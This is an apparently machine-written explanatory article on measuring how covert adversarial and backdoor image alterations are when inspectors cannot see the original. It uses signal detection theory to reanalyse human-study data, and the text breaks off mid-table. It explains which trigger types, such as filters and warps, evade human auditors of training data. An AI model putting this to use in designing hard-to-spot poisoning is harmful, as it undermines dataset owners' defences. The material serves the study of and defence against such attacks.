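# Measuring how noticeable an image alteration is when the original is not shown

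## What does it mean for a change to an image to be covert?

A change to an image is covert to the extent that a stated observer, under stated conditions, fails to notice it. The question arises mostly in machine-learning security, which studies how people can deliberately make trained models fail. A classifier, which is a program that sorts pictures into categories, can misread a slightly altered photograph. Researchers who describe such alterations usually add that people will not notice them, and call them "covert", "stealthy" or "imperceptible". They often don't specify who the observer is or whether that person can compare the picture with the original.

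Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, complain that researchers define stealthiness inconsistently. Some mean that the change is hard to see in the picture. Others mean that the model represents altered pictures much like ordinary ones, that the tampering leaves little trace in the model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training), or that a particular detection program fails. Only the first definition depends on what people can see. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the word in two ways within one paper, *Clean Image May be Dangerous*. They first define stealthiness as tampering with only a small share of a dataset, and later use it for how closely the altered pictures resemble their originals.

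### Pixels, adversarial examples and backdoors

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each number usually runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full strength). A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images that researchers often use for tests, measures 32 by 32 pixels and so contains 3,072 numbers. A picture from the much larger ImageNet collection, cropped to the usual 224 by 224 pixels, contains 150,528. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score.

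An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker changes only the image, not the model, and the pixel-by-pixel change is called the perturbation. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the typical case, in which the perturbation may be too small for a person to observe and people still recognise the object, but the model assigns the image to a category the attacker chose.

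In a backdoor attack, the attacker first tampers with the model. In the most common version, they add a pattern to a small share of the training pictures and give those pictures a label they choose. The model learns to connect the pattern with the label. It then classifies ordinary pictures correctly but outputs the attacker's label whenever the pattern appears. The pattern is called the backdoor trigger, and the standard example, which NIST also uses, is a small square of white pixels.

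People can therefore notice signs of a backdoor either when they check the training pictures or when someone later gives the finished model a picture that carries the trigger. The changes to these two sets of pictures can look different. In Tajalli and colleagues' measurements, the Narcissus attack changed colour values in CIFAR-10 training pictures by at most 16 steps out of 255, but the trigger it used on the finished model changed them by up to 48. Calling such a trigger covert is therefore ambiguous unless the author says which picture they mean.

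### What a budget of 8/255 permits

Researchers who make adversarial examples usually fix a perturbation budget, written ε, in advance. It is the largest change they allow to any colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. A pixel with the values 120, 64 and 200 may then range from 112 to 128 in red, 56 to 72 in green and 192 to 208 in blue.

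A limit of 8/255 is common. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the first large study of whether people notice these alterations, used it as the default, and some papers from 2026 also use it. Other papers allow larger changes. Li and colleagues allowed 8/255 on a subset of ImageNet but 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes tests at 32/255, about an eighth of the whole range.

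The budget caps each number separately but doesn't limit how many numbers change or how the changes are arranged. All 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture may therefore change by 8 at once. Brightening the whole picture uniformly by 8 steps uses the same budget as adding a fine checkerboard of plus and minus 8, though we would expect the two to look different.

### Noise, patches and transformations

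Liu and colleagues sorted the 20 attacks they studied into three groups by what happens to the picture.

- Global noise changes nearly every pixel by a little. Most adversarial examples belong here, along with some backdoor triggers. If a viewer sees anything, it is something like grain or mottling.
- A local patch changes a small region drastically and leaves the rest alone. The patch from BadNets, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, is in their version a black-and-white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a corner, which is 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Other patches show a mug or a watermark.
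- A global transformation alters the look of the whole picture. Examples are an Instagram colour filter, a shift in hue and saturation, a faint Hello Kitty image blended over everything, and a slight elastic warp that bends the picture as if someone had printed it on rubber.

Patches can also be physical objects. NIST lists black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and backdoors triggered by sunglasses or earrings.

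The perturbation budget suits the first group but fits the others badly. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, Tajalli and colleagues found that the BadNets patch changed its most affected colour value by about 214 steps out of 255. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours of the entire picture, changed no value by more than about 5. Yet the patch's total change was little more than half of BppAttack's, so which alteration is smaller depends on the measure. The Instagram filter is large by either measure. In Liu and colleagues' data, its typical change (the root mean squared difference) is about 65 steps, eight times the usual budget, and it affects practically every pixel.

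### Who might look

Liu and colleagues separate three observers by what each has to compare with.

The informed observer has the original of the picture under inspection and can compare the two. This is most likely a dataset owner who kept a clean copy and fears that someone has slipped altered pictures into the training data. The knowledgeable observer lacks the original but has other clean pictures of the same kind, like an auditor who knows what a normal traffic-sign photograph from the collection looks like. The referenceless observer has only the picture. Liu and colleagues have in mind novice users who download a ready-made model from the internet and have never seen its training data.

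Someone in the first position, who has the exact original, hardly needs to look for the change, since a program can subtract one file from the other and list every altered value, however faint. Resaving or compressing one of the files would make this comparison less reliable. Mainly people without the original have to rely on looking.

### Invisible, benign or merely recognisable

For an informed observer, covertness means invisibility, meaning that no difference is apparent when the picture is next to its original. For knowledgeable and referenceless observers, it means visual benignness, meaning that the picture looks normal on its own, whether or not it differs from its original. Liu and colleagues add that these two observers may judge normality differently because the knowledgeable observer knows the dataset.

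Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had drawn similar distinctions in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, based on what the attacker must do. An attacker may have to produce an altered picture that nobody can distinguish from the original, or may only have to supply a picture that arouses no suspicion. In the second case there need not be an original. Their example is a person who uses make-up or prosthetics to pass as someone else on camera. How much the disguise changes the face matters only if the defender saw the bare face first. Otherwise, the disguise only has to pass for a real face.

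They also describe a weaker requirement, that the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past the software that recognises copyrighted video, and may crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers notice immediately but don't mind, because they can still follow the fight. The change works even though it is neither invisible nor benign-looking. Descriptions of adversarial examples, including NIST's, often mention recognisability alongside imperceptibility, but a person who still recognises a stop sign may also have noticed the sticker on it.

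An invisible change to an ordinary-looking picture is also visually benign, because the picture still looks ordinary. But a visually benign change can be visible. An earring that serves as a trigger is in plain view and looks like any other earring. Similarly, nearly everyone in the study by Liu and colleagues spotted the Instagram filter when the original was shown beside it, but most people missed it when they saw the filtered picture alone.

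How well an attacker must hide a change depends on the setting, but attackers seem rarely to need one that nobody can distinguish from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic security problem with that requirement and found no compelling one. In a case reported by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used crude edits such as cropping, masking and blurring. Neither finding covers poisoned training data, where an owner could conceivably have clean copies for comparison, so invisible changes still have some use there.

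### Why authors measure instead of asking people

Most researchers who claim that a change is covert do not test the claim on human viewers. Liu and colleagues found very few attack papers that used human evaluators, and few that even used numerical measurements. Researchers who do test the claim mostly compute a score.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Flashy Backdoor*, give the usual reasons for not relying on human inspection. Datasets are too large to check by eye, and manual inspection is slow, error-prone and subjective. They therefore use measures that compare the altered images with the originals. Almost every such paper uses two of these, PSNR and SSIM. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average size of the pixel differences in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals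 1 for identical images.

Checking a large training set by eye would take a long time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who saw one picture at a time took a median of 66 seconds for 20 pictures. At that pace, one person would need more than 1,200 hours to view the 1.35 million images of ImageNet. Altered images can also be rare. In one experiment, Li and colleagues altered 65 training images, 0.05 per cent of the set, so a random sample of a thousand pictures would contain an average of 0.5 altered images.

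But this shows only that people are poorly suited to filtering whole datasets, not that they would overlook an altered picture put in front of them. Testing that takes only a sample, and Liu and colleagues collected more than 30,000 judgements in six weeks. The objection that human judgements are subjective is more serious, because people do disagree about single pictures. Still, a claim that people will not notice a change is a claim about those judgements, so a score can stand in for them only if it tracks them.

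Recent papers judge covertness by scores that compare the altered image with the original. Li and colleagues write that they use PSNR and SSIM "to evaluate the covertness of poisoned images", and report a PSNR between 29 and 37 and an SSIM between 0.90 and 0.94. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, call their changes near-imperceptible based on five scores, including a PSNR of 36.8 and an SSIM of 0.99. *IU* (2026) describes changes with a PSNR of 26 to 34 as "visually imperceptible". A third measure, LPIPS, compares how a neural network represents the two pictures internally, and is 0 when they are identical. *DSBA* reports an LPIPS of 0.004, while *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* places everything below 0.29, a value about seventy times as high, well within "the imperceptibility threshold". There is no agreed score at which a change stops being visible, and none of these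 cut-offs is supported by an experiment with human viewers.

A firmer cut-off would not solve the deeper problem that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS need both the altered image and its original. The attacker and the researcher writing the paper have both, but the auditor and the ordinary user have only the altered image. Tajalli and colleagues, who compute these scores for ten attacks, acknowledge that the access they assume suits benchmarking but differs from that of a defender who may not know the trigger. They also call the scores imperfect proxies for human perception.

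The scores measure how much a picture differs from its original, but the inspector never sees the original and has to decide whether the picture looks right on its own. The scores could still predict that decision if pictures that differ more from their originals also tend to look stranger. The colour filter counts against this, since it changes a picture a great deal and leaves it looking ordinary. Experiments in which people see one picture at a time are needed to find out how common such cases are, and whether a small change can make a picture look wrong.

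## Why is the verdict subjective when the original is not shown?

Without the original, an inspector can only compare a picture with their memory of how such pictures normally look, and must then decide how much oddness to accept. People can therefore disagree about the same picture because they remember different things or tolerate different amounts of oddness.

Signal detection theory separates that tolerance from the ability to see that something is wrong. Engineers developed it in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon used it to study whether listeners could hear a faint tone in noise (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022, *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*). The standard textbook is *Detection Theory* by Macmillan, Creelman and Hautus.

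### Evidence and criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with someone on a foggy street who wonders whether a person is approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume all contribute evidence. There is usually more evidence when somebody is there, but the amount varies because the fog varies and because nerve cells respond differently to identical input. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion.

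The inspector's evidence about a single picture is how wrong it looks. Altered pictures look more wrong on average, but an untouched photograph can also be grainy, badly lit or oddly coloured, so the two ranges overlap. Wherever the inspector sets the criterion for flagging a picture, some altered pictures may fall below it and some untouched ones above it. Flagging an altered picture is a hit, and flagging an untouched one is a false alarm. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate (the detection rate) and the false-alarm rate. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the inspector needs evidence that overlaps less to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once.

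The theory usually assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for untouched pictures and another, equally wide, for altered ones. Two numbers then describe an observer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and is 0 for someone who cannot tell altered pictures from untouched ones. The criterion, c, is measured from the point where the curves cross. It is positive for someone reluctant to flag pictures and negative for someone who flags them readily.

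Suppose that Ruth and Omar each inspect 100 altered and 100 untouched pictures, one at a time. The figures are invented.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures flagged (hits) | 31 | 84 |
| Untouched pictures flagged (false alarms) | 7 | 50 |
| z(hit rate) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Ruth and Omar are equally good at telling the pictures apart. But a researcher who tested only Ruth and reported only her detection rate could conclude that people miss most of the alterations, and one who tested only Omar could conclude that they catch nearly all of them. Subtracting the false alarms from the hits doesn't solve this, since Ruth then scores 24 points and Omar 34, and neither does overall accuracy, which is 62 per cent for Ruth and 67 per cent for Omar. Stanislaw and Todorov list all of these among the measures that mix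 sensitivity with bias.

d′ has a weakness of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if both curves really are bell-shaped and equally wide, and simple yes/no answers cannot show whether they are. Equal width is doubtful for altered images, because the same change may be obvious in one picture and lost in another, which would spread out the evidence for altered pictures. A hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 also causes trouble, because its z is infinite. One common remedy is to add half a response to each count and one to each number of trials before computing the rates.

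### What moves the criterion

Ruth need not be a timid person. Landy derives the best place for the criterion from how common the signal is and what each kind of mistake costs. If both mistakes cost the same, an observer gives the most correct answers with

c = ln(share of untouched pictures ÷ share of altered pictures) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When half the pictures are altered, c is 0, and an observer with a d′ of 1 flags 69 per cent of the altered pictures. When one in ten is altered, the best c rises to 2.2 and the same observer should flag only 4 or 5 per cent of them. Li and colleagues altered 0.05 per cent of a training set in one experiment. At that rate, the observer would do best to flag nothing.

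The consequences of errors can shift the criterion the other way. Landy's examples are airport baggage screeners and radiologists, who rarely see a bomb or a tumour but can do great harm by missing one. An auditor of training data is in a similar position. If 0.05 per cent of pictures are altered, a neutral criterion is justified only if judging an altered picture correctly is worth about 2,000 times as much as judging an untouched one correctly.

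People usually move the criterion in the direction this arithmetic prescribes, but not far enough, and Landy cites evidence that it can drift during a single block of trials. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute mostly to a change in criterion rather than a reduced ability to see the faults. They also describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that colleagues read the same X-ray differently. Different criteria were part of the reason, so radiologists began checking all the images with a low criterion first, then re-examining the suspicious ones with a high one.

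If half the pictures in an experiment are altered and the participants know that some are, we can't assume that their detection rate will carry over to an inspector who expects no alterations. d′ is more likely to carry over, though being warned may also make people look harder.

### What the observer compares with

The criterion explains only part of the disagreement. d′ is a separation divided by a spread, and without the original, much of the spread comes from differences among the photographs themselves. Suppose an alteration makes a picture look 2 units more wrong. When the original is shown, the scene's oddities appear in both pictures and cancel out, so the spread might be 1 unit, mostly from the observer's imprecision, and d′ is 2. Without the original, the natural variety of photographs might widen the spread to 4 units, which lowers d′ to 0.5. For the same alteration, an observer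 with a neutral criterion would then go from 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms to 60 per cent hits and 40 per cent false alarms.

The remembered standard also differs between people. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) treats a picture as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a particular distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible picture. A scanned handwritten digit is realistic as part of a collection of scanned digits, but not as a photograph. Someone who knows the collection and someone who has never seen it judge against different distributions, so they can reach opposite verdicts even with the same eyesight and criterion.

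### How the form of the question matters

Experimenters can ask about an alteration in several ways, which differ in how often a guess is correct and whether the criterion affects the result.

| Task | Chance level | Does the criterion affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| One picture: altered or not? | 50% if half are altered | Yes |
| Two pictures: same or different? | 50% if half the pairs match | Yes |
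| Two pictures: which one is altered? | 50% | No, but people may favour one position |
| Five pictures: which is the odd one? | 20% | No, but people may favour one position |
| One picture, rated on a scale | Area of 0.5 under the curve of hits against false alarms | Not if the analysis uses the whole curve |

A yes/no task comes closest to what an inspector does without the original. Performance is at chance when the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so someone who flags 30 per cent of altered pictures and 30 per cent of untouched ones is guessing. Düvel and Kopiez warn that researchers sometimes call this design a "two-alternative forced choice" because it has two answer buttons. That term refers to tasks in which the observer sees two items at once and knows there is one of each kind.

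In a real two-way choice, the observer picks whichever picture looks more suspicious, so they don't need a criterion. A d′ of 1 then gives about 76 per cent correct, according to *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, compared with at most 69 per cent in a balanced yes/no task. The gain comes from having two pieces of evidence instead of one, which multiplies the effective d′ by √2. But participants often prefer one position, which inflates their score when the altered picture appears there, so experimenters have to balance the positions.

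But in this format the observer knows that exactly one of the two pictures is altered, which an inspector doesn't know. Düvel and Kopiez faced the same choice in a study of whether listeners could tell a guitar amplifier from a digital imitation of it. They played one recording at a time to 177 people, because people listening to music at home don't have the other version to compare.

Picking the odd one out of five has a similar drawback, since observers can learn what is normal from the four clean pictures, but they don't need to know what kind of alteration to look for. Scores are hard to compare with those from other tasks because chance levels differ. Forty per cent correct is twice the chance level with five pictures, while 50 per cent correct is only chance with two. Craven (1992), in *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures*, provides a conversion to d′.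 *Visual discrimination of optical material properties* used simulation to convert scores from sets with chance levels of 25 and 33 per cent. The right conversion depends on how observers combine what they see. Versfeld, Dai and Green, in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task*, show that the best strategy changes with how strongly the observations are correlated.

A same/different task also depends on the observer's criterion, even though the observer has both pictures. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Deciphering human decision rules in motion discrimination*, asked 54 students whether two fields of dots were moving in the same direction, and compared the answers with eight possible decision rules. Only one rule was consistent with the answers: people estimate the difference and say "different" once it exceeds a preset threshold. So an informed observer applies a criterion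 to the size of a difference rather than to the strangeness of a picture. This criterion matters most for faint changes. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* treats undecided observers as answering "same" in this task but guessing in a two-way choice, which would make a faint change look more covert in the same/different task.

The yes/no formula for d′ is also wrong for same/different answers. In *Near-Merger and Contextual Sensitivity in the Perception of /n-l/ in Sichuan Mandarin*, listeners compared pairs of speech sounds. For one vowel, they answered "different" for 22 per cent of identical pairs and about 37 per cent of differing ones. The yes/no formula gives a d′ of about 0.43 for those rates. The paper's analysis, which assumes that listeners judge the size of the difference, gives 1.03.

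Rating scales reduce the dependence on a single criterion by recording several at once. If people rate each picture from 1 (certainly untouched) to 5 (certainly altered), the analyst can first count only the 5s as flags, then the 4s and 5s, and so on. This gives four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, and a curve through them shows how one rate rises with the other. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and equals the proportion correct that the same observer should achieve in a two-way choice. An average rating still depends on the criterion because one person's 3 is another's 4, and a study without untouched pictures can't correct for that difference.

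### A limit for every observer

All of this concerns how well a particular person does. The pictures alone determine the limit on how well anyone could do, even a program with unlimited computing power.

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) study programs that restore damaged images. They separate distortion, which is how far the result is from the original, from perceptual quality, which is how much the result looks like a natural image regardless of any original. They measure perceptual quality by how far the distribution of a program's results is from that of natural images. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) still takes this approach to image compression. Theis, who calls the same property realism, thinks such comparisons are inadequate and proposes a score for a single image.

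Suppose an observer receives one picture, which is equally likely to be natural or altered, and has to say which. The highest possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if no picture could come from both. Any way of deciding whether a picture is altered amounts to a list of pictures to flag as altered. The hit rate is the probability that an altered picture is on the list, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that a natural one is. With equal numbers of altered and natural pictures, accuracy is ½ × hit rate + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate), or ½ + ½ × (hit rate − false-alarm rate). The best list contains every picture that is more probable as an altered image than as a natural one. This list gives the largest possible gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate,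 which equals the total variation distance, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × total variation distance.

If the distance is 0, nobody can do better than chance. If it is 0.38, as it is for two bell curves with a d′ of 1, the best possible accuracy is 69 per cent. We can also use the formula to work out a minimum distance from an observed accuracy. People in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* judged 66 per cent of single photographs correctly, so, sampling error aside, the distance between the original and manipulated photographs must be at least 0.32.

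A small distance guarantees that nobody can reliably detect the alteration from a single picture, but a large one shows only that the picture contains evidence of the alteration, which people may not be able to see. Theis points out that the formula describes an observer who has studied unlimited examples of both altered and unaltered pictures. Researchers also have to estimate such distances from samples, as measures like FID do, because nobody knows the true distribution of natural photographs.

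Blau and Michaeli's distinction between distortion and realism applies to attacks. A program that ignored its input and returned a random genuine photograph would have very large distortion but perfect realism. Their best-known result, that a restoration program near its limits can reduce distortion only by making its output less realistic, doesn't apply, because it holds when the program has to guess the original from a damaged copy. An attacker has the original, and could achieve zero distortion and perfect realism by changing nothing.

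### A large change that is hard to detect, and a small one that is easy

A colour filter is a less extreme example than that random photograph. Suppose photographs come in ten equally common tints, from 1 (coldest) to 10 (warmest), and a filter makes every picture one step warmer. The filtered pictures range from tint 2 to tint 11. Nine-tenths of them have a tint that is just as common among untouched photographs, and only those at tint 11 can be identified as filtered. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the best possible accuracy is 55 per cent.

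This calculation doesn't depend on how much the pixel values change. One step of tint could shift every value by 65, about the typical change made by the Instagram filter that Liu and colleagues tested, and the ceiling would still be 55 per cent. If the observer also has the original, the ceiling rises to 100 per cent, because an untouched picture is never warmer than its original.

The filter is easier to detect when the observer sees many pictures. Theis notes that a program that always produced the same realistic image would fool someone who saw it once, but not someone who saw it repeatedly. If an observer receives 20 pictures and knows that either all or none of them went through the filter, the best possible accuracy rises from 55 per cent for a single picture to 94 per cent, because there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 filtered pictures has tint 11. Poisoned pictures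 are usually mixed with many clean ones, which makes any pattern harder to find, but they still share a pattern if the trigger changes each of them in the same way.

A faint regular grid might raise some pixel values by one step out of 255 and lower the others by one. That is an eighth of the usual perturbation budget, so any score based on the size of the pixel changes will rate it as tiny. But a program given the pattern can add up the evidence from every pixel. The grid's contribution grows with the number of pixels, while random fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. If the values in one colour channel fluctuate independently by about 20 steps, d′ is the square root of the number of pixels divided by 20. It is 1.6 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 11 for one of 224 by 224, where the program would practically never be wrong. Neighbouring pixels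 in real photographs are not independent, so the exact figures are only illustrative.

A person would probably miss a grid that weak. If it were strong enough to see, though, it would look suspicious even to someone who had never heard of the attack, and Theis's argument helps to explain why. It is tempting to say that a picture looks wrong when it is improbable, but that fails. If a coin lands heads slightly more often than tails, the single most probable sequence is all heads, and anyone who saw a long run of nothing but heads would suspect a fault. What matters is whether some other explanation accounts for the picture better than "this is an ordinary photograph" does, and a simple explanation deserves more weight than a complicated one. Theis's formal score is

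U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

where P(x) is the probability of picture x among natural images and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The score is high when a picture is improbable as a photograph but easy to describe in some other way. An unusual but genuine photograph is improbable too, but it takes a long program to describe, so its score stays low. A grid adds very little to the description ("brighten every eighth line") and makes the picture much less probable as a photograph. No program can compute K exactly, so the score is a definition of realism and not a working detector.

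The verdict on a grid still depends on what the inspector counts as normal. JPEG compression processes a picture in small square blocks, and heavy compression can leave a grid of faint edges between them. An inspector whose collection consists of heavily compressed files will find grids in unaltered pictures too, and so has less reason to flag a grid as a sign of alteration.

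## What happens to detection when the original is taken away?

If the natural variety of photographs helps hide an alteration, people who can't see the original should miss more altered pictures, flag more untouched ones, or both. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by showing the same attacks to informed, knowledgeable and referenceless observers.

### How the experiment worked

Liu and colleagues programmed 20 published attacks, half of them adversarial examples and half backdoors. Some had more than one variant, making 23 in all. The team applied these to six image collections. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain photographs of objects and animals, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The other three contain digits. SVHN has house numbers from Google Street View, SYNDIGIT has computer-generated digits on random backgrounds, and MNIST-M has handwritten digits merged with patches of colour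 photographs. To show every image at 200 by 200 pixels, they shrank the ImageNet pictures, enlarged the small ones fourfold and filled the remaining space with white.

Each questionnaire had 20 items. Informed observers compared an untouched picture with a version altered by a randomly chosen attack and said whether the two looked identical. In 10 per cent of the pairs, the two pictures were identical. Knowledgeable observers saw three untouched pictures from one collection and then judged 20 others from it as benign or suspicious. Referenceless observers did the same without the three samples.

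The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, whom the researchers considered closer to real system administrators than the general public is. A trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, had failed because the workers were evidently guessing. They said "different" for about half of the identical pairs and about half of the pairs that showed completely different pictures.

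The students returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements.

| Observer | Could compare with | Questionnaires | Judgements | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The original | 504 | 9,991 | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Knowledgeable | Three clean samples | 512 | 10,209 | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| Referenceless | Nothing | 510 | 10,169 | 67.9% | 23.70% |

Replacing the original with three samples lowered detection by about 14 percentage points and more than doubled the false alarms. Some of this effect came from a change in the question, from whether two pictures differ to whether one looks suspicious. Observers can learn little about a collection from three pictures, so an auditor who knows the data well might do better than the students did.

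### The loss depends on the kind of change

The averages conceal large differences between attacks.

| Kind of change | With the original | With samples | With nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global noise, adversarial examples | 62.0% | 49.4% | Between 54% and 62% |
| Global noise, backdoors | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Local patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | About 90% |
| Global transformations | 72.9% | About 50% | 53.7% |

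People hardly needed the original to notice a patch. The most conspicuous one, a square from the TrojanNN attack, had detection rates of 98.9, 99.1 and 98.6 per cent in the three conditions. People detected all the other attacks less often once samples replaced the original.

Detection fell most for global transformations when the original was removed, and most of all for the Instagram filter. People noticed the filter in 98.6 per cent of side-by-side views but in only 33 to 39 per cent of views without the original. Even these lower rates overstate how well people recognised it, because observers with no samples also flagged 24 per cent of untouched pictures.

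WaNet, the attack that slightly warps the picture, was hard to notice in every condition. Its detection rate was 28.5 per cent when people saw the original beside it, 17.8 per cent when they had three samples instead, and 32.6 per cent when they had neither. The false alarms suggest that the last rate is highest for some reason other than people being better at spotting the warp with nothing to compare it to.

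### Do people do better without samples?

Liu and colleagues expected observers without reference samples to be the weakest, and were surprised that average detection rose from 62.2 to 67.9 per cent when they removed the samples. They explain that people become "more aggressive" without a reference, and they acknowledge the extra false alarms. They still conclude that their results refute the claim that adversarial examples are likely to escape novices who don't know the dataset.

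The detection rates alone can't settle this. Applying the yes/no formulas for sensitivity and criterion to the published rates gives:

With samples: d′ = 0.31 − (−1.15) = 1.46, and c = 0.42

Without samples: d′ = 0.46 − (−0.72) = 1.18, and c = 0.13

So detection rose because people flagged pictures more readily, even though they were worse at telling altered pictures from untouched ones. Observers without samples had a d′ of 1.18 and caught 68 per cent of the altered pictures. If they had flagged only 12.46 per cent of untouched pictures, as observers with samples did, they would have caught about 51 per cent of the altered ones. If observers with samples had flagged 23.7 per cent of untouched pictures, as those without samples did, they would have caught about 77 per cent.

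The apparent improvement on WaNet also mostly disappears when we account for false alarms. Using the average false-alarm rates, d′ for the warp is about 0.23 with samples and 0.27 without. People were close to guessing in both conditions, but they answered "suspicious" more often in one of them.

Liu and colleagues do not report these values of d′ and c. They are calculated here from pooled rates, and pooling can distort them. For example, two equally large collections could both have a d′ of 1.46 with and without samples, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent in one and rises from 30 to 49 per cent in the other when the samples are removed. Averaging the two collections' rates before calculating d′ would give 1.26 with samples and 1.07 without, a fall of 0.19 even though sensitivity has not changed. Part of the fall from 1.46 to 1.18 could have arisen in this way. Working out how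 much would require separate hit and false-alarm rates for each collection or, better still, for each participant.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference of 0.28. If a tenth of the pictures in these two tests were untouched, as in the side-by-side test, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference would be about 0.14. This calculation treats all answers as independent, though, and 20 answers from the same student are not. People probably discriminate somewhat worse without samples, and the data give no reason to think they do better.

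### Why the side-by-side test needs another formula

We can't put the informed observers' 75.9 and 5.23 per cent into the same formula, because they were judging the difference between two pictures. If they said "different" whenever that difference exceeded some threshold k, a strategy called differencing, then

false-alarm rate = 2Φ(−k/√2)

hit rate = Φ((d′ − k)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve into the proportion lying below it. The √2 appears because the difference between two uncertain impressions varies more than either impression alone. The false-alarm rate has a factor of 2 because random variation can make either picture in an identical pair look stranger.

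With a false-alarm rate of 5.23 per cent, k is about 2.74, and the hit rate then gives a d′ of about 3.7, compared with 2.3 from the yes/no formula.

But differencing is an assumption about what the students did. *d' for Same-different Paradigm*, Knoblauch's manual page for a program that calculates these values, describes a second strategy in which people assess each item independently. Assuming that strategy gives a d′ of about 3.0 for the same data. *computing discriminability a d and bias with r*, another program, recommends the differencing formula when the pairs vary widely, as they did here. The answers can't show which strategy the students used. Petrov (2009), in *Symmetry-based methodology for decision-rule identification in same–different experiments*, shows that the responses to all four possible pairs (AA, BB, AB and BA) carry information about the rule that is lost when they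 are reduced to a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. The informed observers saw only two of these combinations, an original with itself and an original followed by its altered version.

The false alarms came from pairs of pictures with exactly the same pixel values, so there was no difference to see. With roughly 1,000 such pairs, a rate of 5.23 per cent means about 52 false alarms. Liu and colleagues compare them to the ordinary errors people make when labelling data, and if many were careless clicks, neither formula describes them properly. This uncertainty rules out an exact d′ for the informed observers, but both strategies give a value at least about twice the 1.46 of observers with samples.

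*In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) describes a display in which viewers switch between the original and the altered picture in the same position on the screen. This makes flaws easier to identify than a side-by-side view does, so an informed observer using this display might have noticed more than 75.9 per cent of the alterations.

### Untouched pictures that look suspicious

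Some collections drew disproportionately many false alarms. Without samples, people flagged 48.8 per cent of the untouched MNIST-M pictures, compared with 30.3 per cent when shown three samples. MNIST-M pictures are handwritten digits with scraps of photographs running through them, which looks like tampering to anyone who doesn't know the whole collection is like that. For ImageNet, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5.5 per cent in every condition. Most people already know what an ordinary photograph looks like, and the ImageNet pictures were much sharper than the enlarged ones. Liu and colleagues note that many of the tiny images contain blur, unnatural edges or stray objects before anyone alters them.

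This suggests another explanation for the fall in c from 0.42 to 0.13. The observers may have kept the same threshold, but everything looked stranger to them because they had no samples to show what was normal. Calling them "more aggressive" implies instead that they began to accept weaker evidence. The formula gives the same c in both cases.

If viewers had only become more suspicious, false alarms should have risen for ImageNet too, and they may have. The rise for MNIST-M, from 30.3 to 48.8 per cent, is a shift of about 0.49 on the z scale. The same shift would raise the ImageNet rate from about 2 to 5.5 per cent, which is compatible with the published limit. Exact ImageNet rates for each condition would help to separate the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because an auditor can correct a poor sense of what is normal by browsing clean pictures, whereas instructions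 or incentives are a more obvious remedy for excessive suspicion.

### An audit in which 1 per cent of pictures are altered

A high detection rate does not mean that a flagged picture is probably altered. Suppose an auditor inspects 10,000 pictures, 100 of them altered, and performs as the students did.

| | With the original | With samples | With nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
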